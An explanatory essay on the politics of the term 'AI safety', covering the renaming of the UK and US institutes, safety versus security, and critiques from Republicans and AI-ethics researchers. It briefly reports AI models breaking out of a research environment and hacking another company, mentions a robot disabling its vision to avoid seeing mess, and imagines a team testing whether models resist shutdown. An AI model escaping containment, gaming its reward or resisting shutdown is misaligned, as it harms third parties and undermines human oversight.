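# Is "AI safety" a politically contested term, and do its ideas survive a change of name?

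## What "AI safety" means, and how to tell whether an idea outlives its name

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. For years the phrase named a small research field. Then, in November 2023, the UK used it in the name of a government body, the AI Safety Institute, founded to test the most capable AI models. The United States set up a partner institute of the same name inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Both governments have since dropped "safety" from the names. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, according to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025,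 and by November 2026 it had a third name, which is the title of NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The American case is the odder of the two, because the institute had started from two premises that both contained the word "safety". *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) gives them as "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and "AI safety depends on science". It is hard to judge whether the work changed with the name without knowing what "safety" originally covered, and the people who used the word never agreed on that.

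### From accidents to all harms

The phrase "safe AI" is older than the field. M. Rodd used it in the title of a 1995 journal article, "Safe AI—is this possible?". According to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), Roman Yampolskiy coined "AI safety" in 2010 as shorthand for "artificial intelligence safety engineering", a line of research he was advocating. Until then, researchers had mostly used the terms "machine ethics" or "Friendly AI".

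Early AI safety researchers worried about machines that did not yet exist and gave little thought to hackers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who analysed artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work) as a threat to human survival. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) explain in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that safety in those years meant protecting humanity from powerful systems, whatever the internal cause of their behaviour.

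The term then moved into ordinary machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. Its running example is a robot that cleans offices. The designer may give the robot the wrong objective, so that it knocks over a vase to clean faster, or disables its own vision because it is rewarded when it sees no mess. The designer may also have the right objective but no easy way to check whether the robot is meeting it. For example, the robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but it cannot ask about every object. Accidents can also come from the learning process, as when the robot tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet or carries habits from an office onto a factory floor.

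None of these cases involves an attacker or a superhuman machine. Amodei and colleagues thought that discussing extreme scenarios could lead to needless speculation. They also supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economic effects, but treated it as separate.

Seven years later, the British government used "AI safety" far more broadly. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defines it as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI. These harms can be "deliberate or accidental", can be physical, psychological, social or economic, and can affect anyone from a single person to the whole world. The document calls this a working definition and acknowledges disagreement about several of its key terms.

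There was disagreement about what "safety" covered even when the institute opened on 2 November 2023, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would explore everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed at the same summit by the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, used the word more narrowly. It listed safety as one concern beside fairness, privacy and bias mitigation, and its discussion of the particular safety risks of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) referred to "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control".

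### Safety and security

English speakers talk of aviation safety when an engine might fail and of airport security when somebody might bring a bomb. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) gives both terms as examples and notes that Chinese has one word, anquan, for both ideas. If a translator uses anquan for both the old and the new name of the British institute, the two names are the same in Chinese.

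Lin and colleagues give the AI example of a driverless car that is safe but insecure: it drives well in normal traffic, but a remote hacker could take over the steering. A medical system that keeps out every data thief is secure, but it may still be unsafe because its built-in biases harm patients.

The two problems call for different methods. Lin and colleagues use a message from Alice to Bob to show why. If noise on the line might garble the message, Alice can attach a checksum, a number computed from the text. Bob repeats the computation, and a mismatch reveals the error. A checksum is useless against an eavesdropper who rewrites the message, because she can compute a new one to match. Alice and Bob then need a code that depends on a secret key. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with probabilities. A fault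 that chance would trigger once in a million times might occur every time if an attacker controls the trigger. Safety engineers can therefore learn a good deal from failure rates, while security engineers have to plan for the worst case. If a body really moves from safety to security, outsiders should be able to see the change in the tests it runs and the people it hires.

"Security" is also ambiguous. Qi and colleagues use it to mean protecting an AI system from people who want to steal, corrupt or disrupt it, as the British government did in 2023. When Kyle renamed the institute, he meant protecting the public from people who use AI, for instance to develop chemical weapons or commit fraud. "AI security" now covers both kinds of protection against adversaries. But the 2023 definition of safety already covered deliberate harm, including harm from criminals armed with AI, so much of what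 a "security" institute does was "safety" work under the old name.

Confusion over the words can do practical harm. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who campaign for "AI safety" rules and assume these will cover attackers. In their example, policymakers who know the older distinction between safety and security, from nuclear power for instance, then write rules that leave attackers out. Changing the name from safety to security creates the opposite risk, that the rules will leave out accidents because everyone is thinking about attackers.

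### Three families of harm

Most disagreement about scope concerns three kinds of harm. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside their operators' intentions and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Societal harms, such as discrimination, manipulation or loss of privacy, spread through ordinary use. The British government used this division in a paper it issued shortly before the Bletchley summit, as the IET, a British engineering institution, reported at the time.

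The accidents of 2016 don't fit the scheme neatly. A robot that breaks a vase has malfunctioned, but it is a case of loss of control only if its owner can't switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, written by about 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, as the human rights lawyer Mando Rachovitsa describes in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. It counts both bias and loss of control as malfunctions, and effects on jobs, privacy and the environment as systemic risks.

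People's stated definition of AI safety may also differ from how they use the term. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish the manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, from the operative concept, which determines how they apply the word. They argue that many researchers would agree that AI safety is about preventing harm from AI in general. In practice, the same researchers often reserve the term for catastrophes from future systems, or treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which leaves work on bias, misinformation or privacy at the margin. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor the broad concept, and they think the boundary matters because it affects which research people take seriously and which experts get a hearing in politics.

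*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed papers, seems to contradict this. It found a wide range of motives and problems in the literature, well beyond existential risk. Both findings can be true if scattered authors work on many kinds of harm while the organisations best known for "AI safety" talk mostly about catastrophe.

| Who uses the term | Misuse | Loss of control | Societal harms |
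|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | No | Partly, through accidents | No |
| UK government, founding paper of the institute, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration, on frontier risks, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Mostly as separate concerns |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025, as Rachovitsa describes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | No, if deliberate: that is security | Yes | Some, such as bias |
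| Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Label, concept and function

A label is the word people use, a concept is the idea the word refers to, and a function is the work an institution does on that idea. Each can change without the others. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order, which Business Today quotes in *'AI is like fake news'*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. The label has therefore changed but the concept, for now, has not. Trump also told officials to draft a possible new definition within 60 days, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Researchers use "superintelligence" differently, to mean a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities.

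Institutions are harder to judge, because their function has many parts. An outsider can compare seven things before and after a renaming:

1. Risks covered. Which of the three families of harm does the official remit include?
2. Tests run. Which capability evaluations (tests of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help to build a weapon) do the staff carry out?
3. Access to models before release. Do companies still hand them over, and early enough for the results to matter?
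4. Publication. Can people outside government read what the testers found?
5. Staff and money.
6. Independence. To whom does the director answer, and can that person change or bury a finding?
7. Influence on decisions. Does a government or a company ever act differently because of the work?

The remit and the tests mostly show what has happened to the concept. It can survive there while the function weakens, if staff keep testing for the same dangers but have less money, or if nobody reads the results or acts on them. The American centre kept testing frontier models in 2026 with little effect on what the government did about them, according to sources in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. By November it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

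Conversely, a government may remove a risk from a body's remit while the staff keep testing for it, because the test serves another purpose or because nobody told them to stop. A function can even grow while the concept shrinks, if a body gets more money to look for fewer kinds of harm. A body with a narrow name can also have a fairly broad remit. Under its new name, the UK AI Security Institute still lists autonomous systems and "societal resilience" among the risks it studies.

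The comparison has to start from what a body could do before its name changed. The British institute was never a regulator. Its founders wrote in 2023 that it would not certify any system as safe and would have no responsibility for release decisions, so if it lacks those powers today, the renaming did not take them away. A decline that follows a new name may also have little to do with the renaming, because budgets shrink and directors leave for many reasons.

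Suppose a country has a Food Safety Agency. Its inspectors swab meat plants for salmonella, test new products before they go on sale, and publish the results monthly. The health ministry normally recalls any product the agency tells it to. A new minister then renames the agency the Food Security Agency and announces that it will protect the nation's food from sabotage and hostile powers.

A year later an auditor goes through the seven points. The remit now includes deliberate contamination but not carelessness by butchers. Inspectors still swab for salmonella, because the same swab detects it however it got there, and producers still send in new products before sale. The budget has risen by a fifth, mostly for border checks. But the monthly results now go only to the minister's office, which also appoints the director and clears her reports. In the last outbreak the laboratory found the bad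 batch within two days, but the ministry did not recall it for three weeks, until retailers had stopped objecting.

The idea of accidental contamination has disappeared from the agency's remit, but its laboratory still uses it. A visitor to the laboratory would conclude that only the agency's name had changed. Yet the people who ate the meat during those three weeks had lost most of what the old agency did for them, and they would have lost it even if the minister had kept the old name and made the other changes.

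## The objections to the word "safety", from two sides

The phrase "AI safety" has critics in two camps, and their complaints are nearly opposite. Many Republicans and opponents of regulation say that officials stretched the phrase until it covered political speech and contested ideas about race and sex. Many researchers on AI ethics and accountability say that the people who used it worried about machines that might one day kill everyone and neglected people whom ordinary software was already harming.

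### The Republican case

President Biden signed an executive order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump attacked it on free-speech grounds. The Washington Times (2024) reported that at a rally in Iowa that December, Trump promised to cancel the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican platform of July 2024, quoted in Fortune (2024), called the order "dangerous", said it hindered innovation, and accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The party promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. Neither of these platform sentences mentions safety. In January 2025 Trump replaced Biden's order with his own, the White House's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence*, which calls for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

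Vice President JD Vance challenged the word at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), is the fullest official statement of the case against the word. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He referred to authoritarian regimes without naming China, and promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States.

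He also said that when a "massive incumbent" wants safety regulations, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He accused governments, businesses and nonprofits of using AI to push unpopular social agendas, citing image generators that had depicted George Washington as black.

The argument about speech is stronger than that example suggests. Suppose a government institute lists misinformation among the harms of AI. Somebody then has to decide which claims are misinformation, and during an election or an epidemic that is partly a political judgement. A company that wants good relations with the institute has a reason to train its chatbot to agree with those judgements, even if no law requires it. Millions of people then hear the officials' view, which no legislature voted on, from a machine that seems neutral, and anyone who protests appears to be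 against safety. Vance said it is one thing to stop a predator from preying on a child online, and "something quite different" to stop an adult from reading an opinion that the government thinks is misinformation.

His supporters saw this as a central part of the speech. The free-market R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for rejecting "speech-limiting" regulation, and The Daily Signal (2025), a conservative outlet, took him to mean that too much risk aversion fuels ideological censorship.

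Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave similar reasons when he renamed the American institute in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He gave no example of either. His complaint is an odd one to make against "safety", since the guise he objected to was national security, and in the same statement he promised to keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards". At his confirmation hearing a few months earlier, Lutnick had praised NIST and its AI work, saying the agency had "some of the greatest scientists in the world", according to Fortune (2025).

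### Which of these objections concern the word

The arguments about cost, incumbents and foreign rivals are about policy, so they apply whatever the rules are called. If a licence costs a start-up a million dollars, it costs the same whether Congress calls the law the AI Safety Act or the AI Quality Act. Renaming an institute doesn't answer these arguments, but repealing the rules would, even if the institute kept its old name.

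Two complaints do concern the word. The first is that it makes danger the starting point for any discussion of AI. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, welcomed Vance's speech as a move away from treating AI as "inherently a safety issue". The investor Gavin Baker made a related complaint in August 2026. According to Kahn (2026), he blamed Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for feeding public hostility to AI, which had contributed to opposition to data centres. Amodei replied that the public had lost trust in the industry mainly for other reasons, and that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

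The other complaint is that the term covers too much. The British definition of 2023 ranged from bias to loss of control, so a voter who favours "AI safety" because she fears bioweapons may unintentionally endorse an official view of misinformation as well. Either a narrower term or a narrower definition of "safety" would help.

Vance himself did not reject safety. He ended by saying that not all concerns about it "go out the window, but focus matters". He promised to protect AI from theft and misuse, and to keep adversaries from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people". The British government had called much of this "safety". In *Emergency blog post*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage considered Vance's concession stronger in some respects than the summit's leaked statement. Brundage shared some of Vance's concerns about bureaucracy and agreed that governments should beware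 of capture by industry, but he thought some safety rules were less burdensome than their opponents believed.

### Speech and bias at the early institutes

NIST changed its vocabulary before the American institute changed its name. In early March 2025 it sent a new research agreement to members of the institute's consortium, which had started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners, according to The National. The trade magazine B&T, citing Wired, reports that the agreement dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of members. Biometric Update describes a broader instruction for the scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. B&T's narrower account is safer to rely on because it keeps to what changed in the agreement.

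The old agreement gives the Republicans some support. It encouraged members to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth, and it mentioned tools for tracking misinformation. British ministers had also promised that their institute would look at bias and misinformation.

Work on speech or bias does not seem to have been the main part of the institute's work, however. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the renamed institute's primary role appeared "more or less the same", since it would still evaluate the capabilities and vulnerabilities of AI and act as industry's contact in government. If speech or bias had taken up much of the institute's time, Lutnick's reform should have noticeably reduced its duties. This evidence is only indirect, because FedScoop was comparing official descriptions on the day of the announcement, and those don't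 show how much time staff spent on each duty.

The charge of censorship is weaker. The American institute worked through voluntary agreements and the British one had no say over releases, so neither could order a company to change its chatbot's answers. The image generators that Vance mocked were commercial products. He also attacked the Digital Services Act and the GDPR, but these European laws govern online platforms and personal data, and neither set up a safety institute. A company might still have altered its model under informal pressure from the testers, but neither Vance nor Lutnick cited a case of this.

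The administration still treated bias as a harm. In its new agreement, NIST asked members to reduce "ideological biases". In July 2025 Trump signed an order that bars federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The order lists diversity, equity and inclusion and critical race theory as examples, and calls them an "existential threat to reliable AI". So the two parties were arguing about which biases matter. Republicans could fairly complain that Biden's officials had presented one answer to that question as technical expertise, but Democrats could fairly make the same complaint about Trump's order. The order may have a stronger effect on what chatbots say, because a company that ignores it can lose a government contract.

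### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or one company in it, bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In the essay, quoted by 404 Media, Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and urged companies to be open about what they were building.

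To see how such a strategy would work, suppose a law requires tests and paperwork that cost every AI company $5 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $5 billion, but half for a start-up with revenue of $10 million, which would probably close. The large company would have removed a competitor for $5 million, and could say, perhaps sincerely, that it only wanted the public to be safe.

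The newsletter From the New World, which is fiercely hostile to the AI safety movement, claims that two billionaires, Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz, funded almost the entire movement, which then shaped Biden's policy. Bankman-Fried was also a major investor in Anthropic, so the campaigners and the company each gained from the other's success. The newsletter cites court filings for the investment but gives no comparable evidence for the "collusion" it alleges, and a shared funder does not show that two groups planned a policy together.

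Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his post, and Amodei gave a fuller answer. Kahn reports that Amodei said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models.

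If Amodei's description is right, the exemptions remove most of the advantage in the example. If the $5 million law applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, the start-up pays nothing and its giant competitor pays in full. Anthropic's large rivals would face the same duties as Anthropic. The charge still has some force, because a law that covers only the most advanced models also covers a newcomer that builds one. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case. A developer cannot recall copies that other people already have, so a rule that required developers to be able to withdraw their models would in effect ban open ones. Amodei said he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks. Whether Sacks is right about the effect on competition depends largely on how legislators write the rules for open-weight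 models.

The charge also applies better to one company than to business as a whole. Vance said the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were "very often" incumbents, yet the Chamber of Commerce applauded his move away from safety. A rule that suits a large company may still be worth having. Kahn points out that restaurant chains probably find it easier than family businesses to comply with food safety rules, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and he thinks its diners are better off with the rules.

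Sacks also argued that a regulator, which he called "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that license drivers, would keep models waiting for approval while China adopted no such constraints. Kahn answered that some Chinese rules, such as those on identifying AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones, and that the United States won the Cold War with fairly strict rules on nuclear material. Neither man estimated how long the wait would be, though it would hardly matter in a race with China if it lasted a week and might matter a great deal if it lasted a year.

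### The case from AI ethics

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a different complaint in the journal *Science* in 2023. According to their abstract, reproduced in the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?*, major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which dealt with harm from existing products. The British government had just invested £100 million in a taskforce on the new models. Lazar and Nelson feared that the money was going to a technical agenda that was "inadequate" to the most important questions.

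They called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as studying an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For example, if a welfare office buys a program to detect fraud, a technical test measures how often the program accuses the wrong person. A sociotechnical study also examines whether caseworkers ever overrule the program, how a family can appeal, and what the family lives on while it waits. Even a program with a low error rate could do a lot of damage if nobody reads the appeals.

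Lazar and Nelson wanted to keep the word "safety" but broaden its meaning. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights offered a precedent. According to Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), the Blueprint's principle of safe and effective systems included independent audits, limits on the use of data, and protection against discrimination and bias. Harding and Kirk-Giannini likewise argue that people should judge each effort to prevent harm on its merits, whether or not it falls within the field's traditional boundary.

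A broader definition would not satisfy Brian Chen, policy director of the research organisation Data & Society. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) takes up other researchers' suggestion that "AI safety" is less a concept than a well-funded, well-connected community that increasingly sets the terms of public debate. Chen grants that the Biden administration had put harms in housing, work and education under the heading of "safe AI", alongside technical rules for frontier models. He thinks this was clever politics but a bad compromise, because once activists accept the heading, they can ask for audits, evaluations and reports but have trouble asking whether a company should be collecting the data or monitoring its workers at all.

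Chen's evidence is a historical parallel from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. President Truman's administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs and described this protection as a right to safety from "lawless violence". The phrase implied that lawful violence was acceptable. Reformers came to focus on whether the police followed proper procedures, and governments modernised the police and eventually built more prisons. Chen fears that "safe AI" could likewise lead to well-audited surveillance.

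### Did "safety" crowd out present harms?

The British renaming supports the ethics critics. When the government renamed the institute, it said the institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and disinformation, according to Fortune. The broad 2023 definition had included these harms, but they were the first ones ministers dropped.

The critique has a harder time explaining what happened at NIST. The terms removed from its consortium agreement included "AI fairness" and "responsible AI", which the ethics researchers themselves use. If the safety label had been drawing attention away from their concerns, removing it should have brought those concerns more attention, but they were dropped from the same document. Chen could reply that they were dropped because Biden's officials had linked them to the label. But a separate fairness programme would have been at least as vulnerable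 under a president who had campaigned against "Radical Leftwing ideas".

The complaint that safety researchers preferred speculative risks was also easier to make in 2023. Kahn reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment in July 2026 and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. This is a present harm of the kind safety researchers had been warning about, which makes it harder to claim that one camp studies real harms and the other imaginary ones. The incident doesn't establish that AI could exterminate humanity, however, and it doesn't help a family whose benefits a faulty program has stopped.

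Chen also reports the accusation that people who warn of extinction are distracting the public from their own business interest in AI. Lazar and Nelson's observation about the "trust and safety" teams gives this some weight, because a company that pays for research on future models while dismissing the people who handle today's complaints has chosen which problem to work on. But a company can make that choice because nobody requires it to do both, and renaming the research would not change that.

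Some safety researchers have accepted much of the criticism. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges past conflict between the groups over priorities and solutions, but finds "significant overlap" in the outcomes they want from AI. It proposes extending safety research to the interactions between people and AI systems, and cites Lazar and Nelson in support. This answers Lazar and Nelson well, but is a poor answer to Chen, who worries that a broad agenda under the name of safety will absorb the people who would otherwise oppose the companies.

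### Where the critics agree

Chen and From the New World would make uneasy allies, but both oppose what they see as a rich, well-connected network that gained influence over policy by talking about catastrophe. Both mention effective altruism, a movement devoted to working out how to do the most good. Vance and Chen both think large companies can profit from the language of safety. They also object to how Biden's officials grouped discrimination and frontier models under one reassuring label. Vance's side thinks the label gave contested social aims a respectability they had not earned, while Chen thinks it reduced those aims to paperwork.

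Sacks and Chen disagree about whose power is the danger. Sacks says that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", and his remedy is fewer rules and more competitors. Chen is concerned with what companies do to workers and to the people whose data they collect. In his view, more competition is no improvement if the competing companies all monitor their warehouse staff.

A program that ranks job applicants might mark women down because it learned from past hiring decisions. In Chen's view, auditing the scores is not enough, and workers should be able to challenge whether the program is used at all. A critic on Vance's side would worry more about an official telling the seller what a fair ranking looks like. If the government removes bias from its institute's remit, it satisfies that critic and takes away even the audit that Chen considers insufficient.

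## Two views of renaming: protection for the work, or a change of purpose

When the British and American governments dropped the word "safety" in 2025, some people who cared about the work took it calmly, since the testing would go on under a name that Republicans could accept. Others thought ministers were using the new names to abandon part of the work without having to defend the decision.

### The case for not minding

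Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, took both changes calmly. "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on," he said when Britain renamed its institute (MacKenzie, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*). He thought safety and security went together, because a country cannot be secure if its AI is unsafe. In June he called the American change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He worried more about whether Congress would give the centre enough money and authority. MacKenzie added that NIST had begun its work on frontier AI under the first Trump administration, a point an advocate might make to encourage the president to see the programme as his own.

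Semafor's 2024 article *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* argued that the old name had put the work in danger, a stronger claim than Carson's. If the people who try to keep criminals from making bioweapons must also ensure that image generators show ethnic diversity, it argued, anger about the images can damage the work on weapons. The article called this exposure to "toxic political discourse". Alondra Nelson, who had wanted a broader approach to safety, replied in the article that the term had always covered a mixture of issues and that some people now wanted to narrow it.

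Events in Washington fit the stronger argument fairly well. In February 2025, after reports of cuts at NIST, Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, judged the US institute "effectively done for". It still had "safety" in its name then, but by June it had been renamed and still existed. Legislation in Congress offers a similar case. In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which, as Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association explained, would have formally established the institute under its original name. By February 2026 Carson was endorsing an act of the same title, and another supporter praised it for authorising the renamed centre, according to Senator Young's office (2026). A statute would make the centre harder for a later commerce secretary to abolish. However, nobody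 can know whether the institute would have survived 2025 under its old name, and the administration may have kept it simply because it found the testing useful.

Officials also seem to have decided the American institute's duties and name separately. A few days before the announcement, two sources told Axios that the new name would keep the word "safety" (*AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, 2025). One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. Officials then chose a name without "safety", but the trade publication MLex concluded in *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role* that the work had not changed dramatically. It attributed the new name to Republicans' aversion to the word "safety".

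Some people who wanted a change of purpose were disappointed. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, complained in ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that the government was "doubling down" on narrow AI risk. She said Britain should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using the technology. She had no interest in reassuring safety researchers, so her complaint is decent evidence that the British body was still working on risk.

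### The case for minding

Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School, became more worried about the American change over time. The day after the announcement, Carvão (2025) wrote that it confirmed the administration's commitment to AI standards and moved the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". A month later, he and two Harvard students wrote that the new name "codifies governing intent". They expected security work to be well documented and measurable but possibly too narrow. Safety work, as they used the word, also had to address long-term risks and harm across society.

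Carvão and colleagues relied mainly on what people had said. In March 2025 OpenAI had asked the government to turn the institute into a "front door" for companies, and in June Lutnick announced that the centre would be industry's primary point of contact. His announcement closely resembled OpenAI's request, although FedScoop listed the role of industry contact among the things that had stayed the same. The researchers also analysed 10,068 public comments on the administration's AI Action Plan. Among the big technology companies' submissions, 41% favoured faster development with fewer restraints, while close to 94% of civil society respondents concentrated on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. But people who send comments to the government are not a representative sample of the public, and these people were commenting on a national plan, not on the change of name. Their comments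 show that the administration had heard from many who wanted safety work, but not whether a new name would end it.

The Center for AI Policy made a more specific complaint about Britain. The risks on the government's new list, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, all had a clear perpetrator, but an AI system running a power grid or a water supply can fail without one. Studying only misuse, it wrote, is like ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is. Still, it thought the name was not worth debating, and that the Americans could copy it if their institute kept working on both misuse and the technical risks of the systems themselves.

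The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, was less concerned with the British institute's new name than with the military use of AI. The renamed institute was to work with the defence ministry's science laboratory, and companies were offering their models for military use. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, feared that officials acting "under the banner of security" would examine these models superficially and approve them before they were ready. Khlaaf (2025) wanted evaluators whom industry partnerships could not influence. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) explains why a superficial approval would be hard to challenge. During the Cold War, the first analysts of nuclear risk helped to set thresholds for how much risk society would accept, and engineers still judge defence systems against them. Governments have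 agreed on no such thresholds for AI, and restoring the word "safety" would not create them, so critics have no accepted figure with which to challenge a tester's decision to pass a model for military use.

British officials gave two accounts of the change that do not quite agree. In a letter of 24 February, ten days after he announced the new name in Munich, Peter Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that it "better reflects" the institute's focus on risks with security implications. If so, the focus came before the name. But a spokesperson for his department told UKTN (2025) that the mandate was "now crystal clear", which implies that ministers had settled something about it. Dudfield, of the fact-checking charity Full Fact, told UKTN it was "simply incorrect" to leave transparency and bias out of safety. He feared that the largest internet platforms would end up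 deciding what data AI models learn from.

Rachovitsa goes further than any of these critics and writes that both renamed bodies now focus only on security risks. That is hard to reconcile with the British institute's own list, which still includes autonomous systems. Dane Sherrets, a researcher at the security company HackerOne, saw some safety-related work continuing in Britain, such as preventing AI from generating images of child sexual abuse. But this is weak evidence that work beyond security continued, because Kyle's list of security risks also included child abuse material. According to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), AI researchers and ethical hackers were already including safety concerns in their security tests.

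### How a name could reach the laboratory

Suppose ten people at a safety institute study whether AI models resist being switched off. The government renames it a security institute and leaves the team alone. The team is looking for a fault in the model, which can exist without an attacker, so it isn't obvious that a security institute should employ them.

Hiring may change first. Two of the ten leave for ordinary reasons, and the institute advertises their jobs. The word "security" attracts people who have spent their careers defending computer networks. The director hires two of them, who are excellent but would rather test whether a model can break into a bank's computers than do the team's existing work. The new name could also help the team by attracting a specialist from an intelligence agency who would never have applied to work on "safety". I know of no count of how often either has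 happened at the AI institutes.

Political pressure on wording began earlier in climate research. Philip Mote of Oregon State University told NPR (2017) that some people had left the field altogether.

When the director asks for next year's money, a request for "security" may do well with a finance ministry that has just raised defence spending, but the official who drafts it will put the bank break-ins on the first page. A project can also lose its whole budget because of its label. *At the National Science Foundation, 'climate change' is disappearing from proposals* (Government Executive, 2026) quotes an anonymous scientist at the US Department of Agriculture about a project on growing plants without soil. It had little to do with climate, but staff had labelled it as climate research to please the Biden administration. Trump's cost-cutters then eliminated it along with every other project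 marked "CC", for climate change. This is one person's account, but it suggests that a fashionable name isn't safe, since a later government might dislike "innovation" or "Super Intelligence" as much as this one dislikes "safety".

Partners adjust what they offer after a renaming. A company that lends the institute an unreleased model negotiates over what the testers may do with it. Under the new name, the company can agree to the hacking tests and ask why a security body needs the others. The National (2026) reported that when NIST took "safety" out of its consortium's name in 2026, it invited new members and said the group would "continue some of its previous work". That wording gave members who had joined to work on safety some reason to wonder which work would be dropped.

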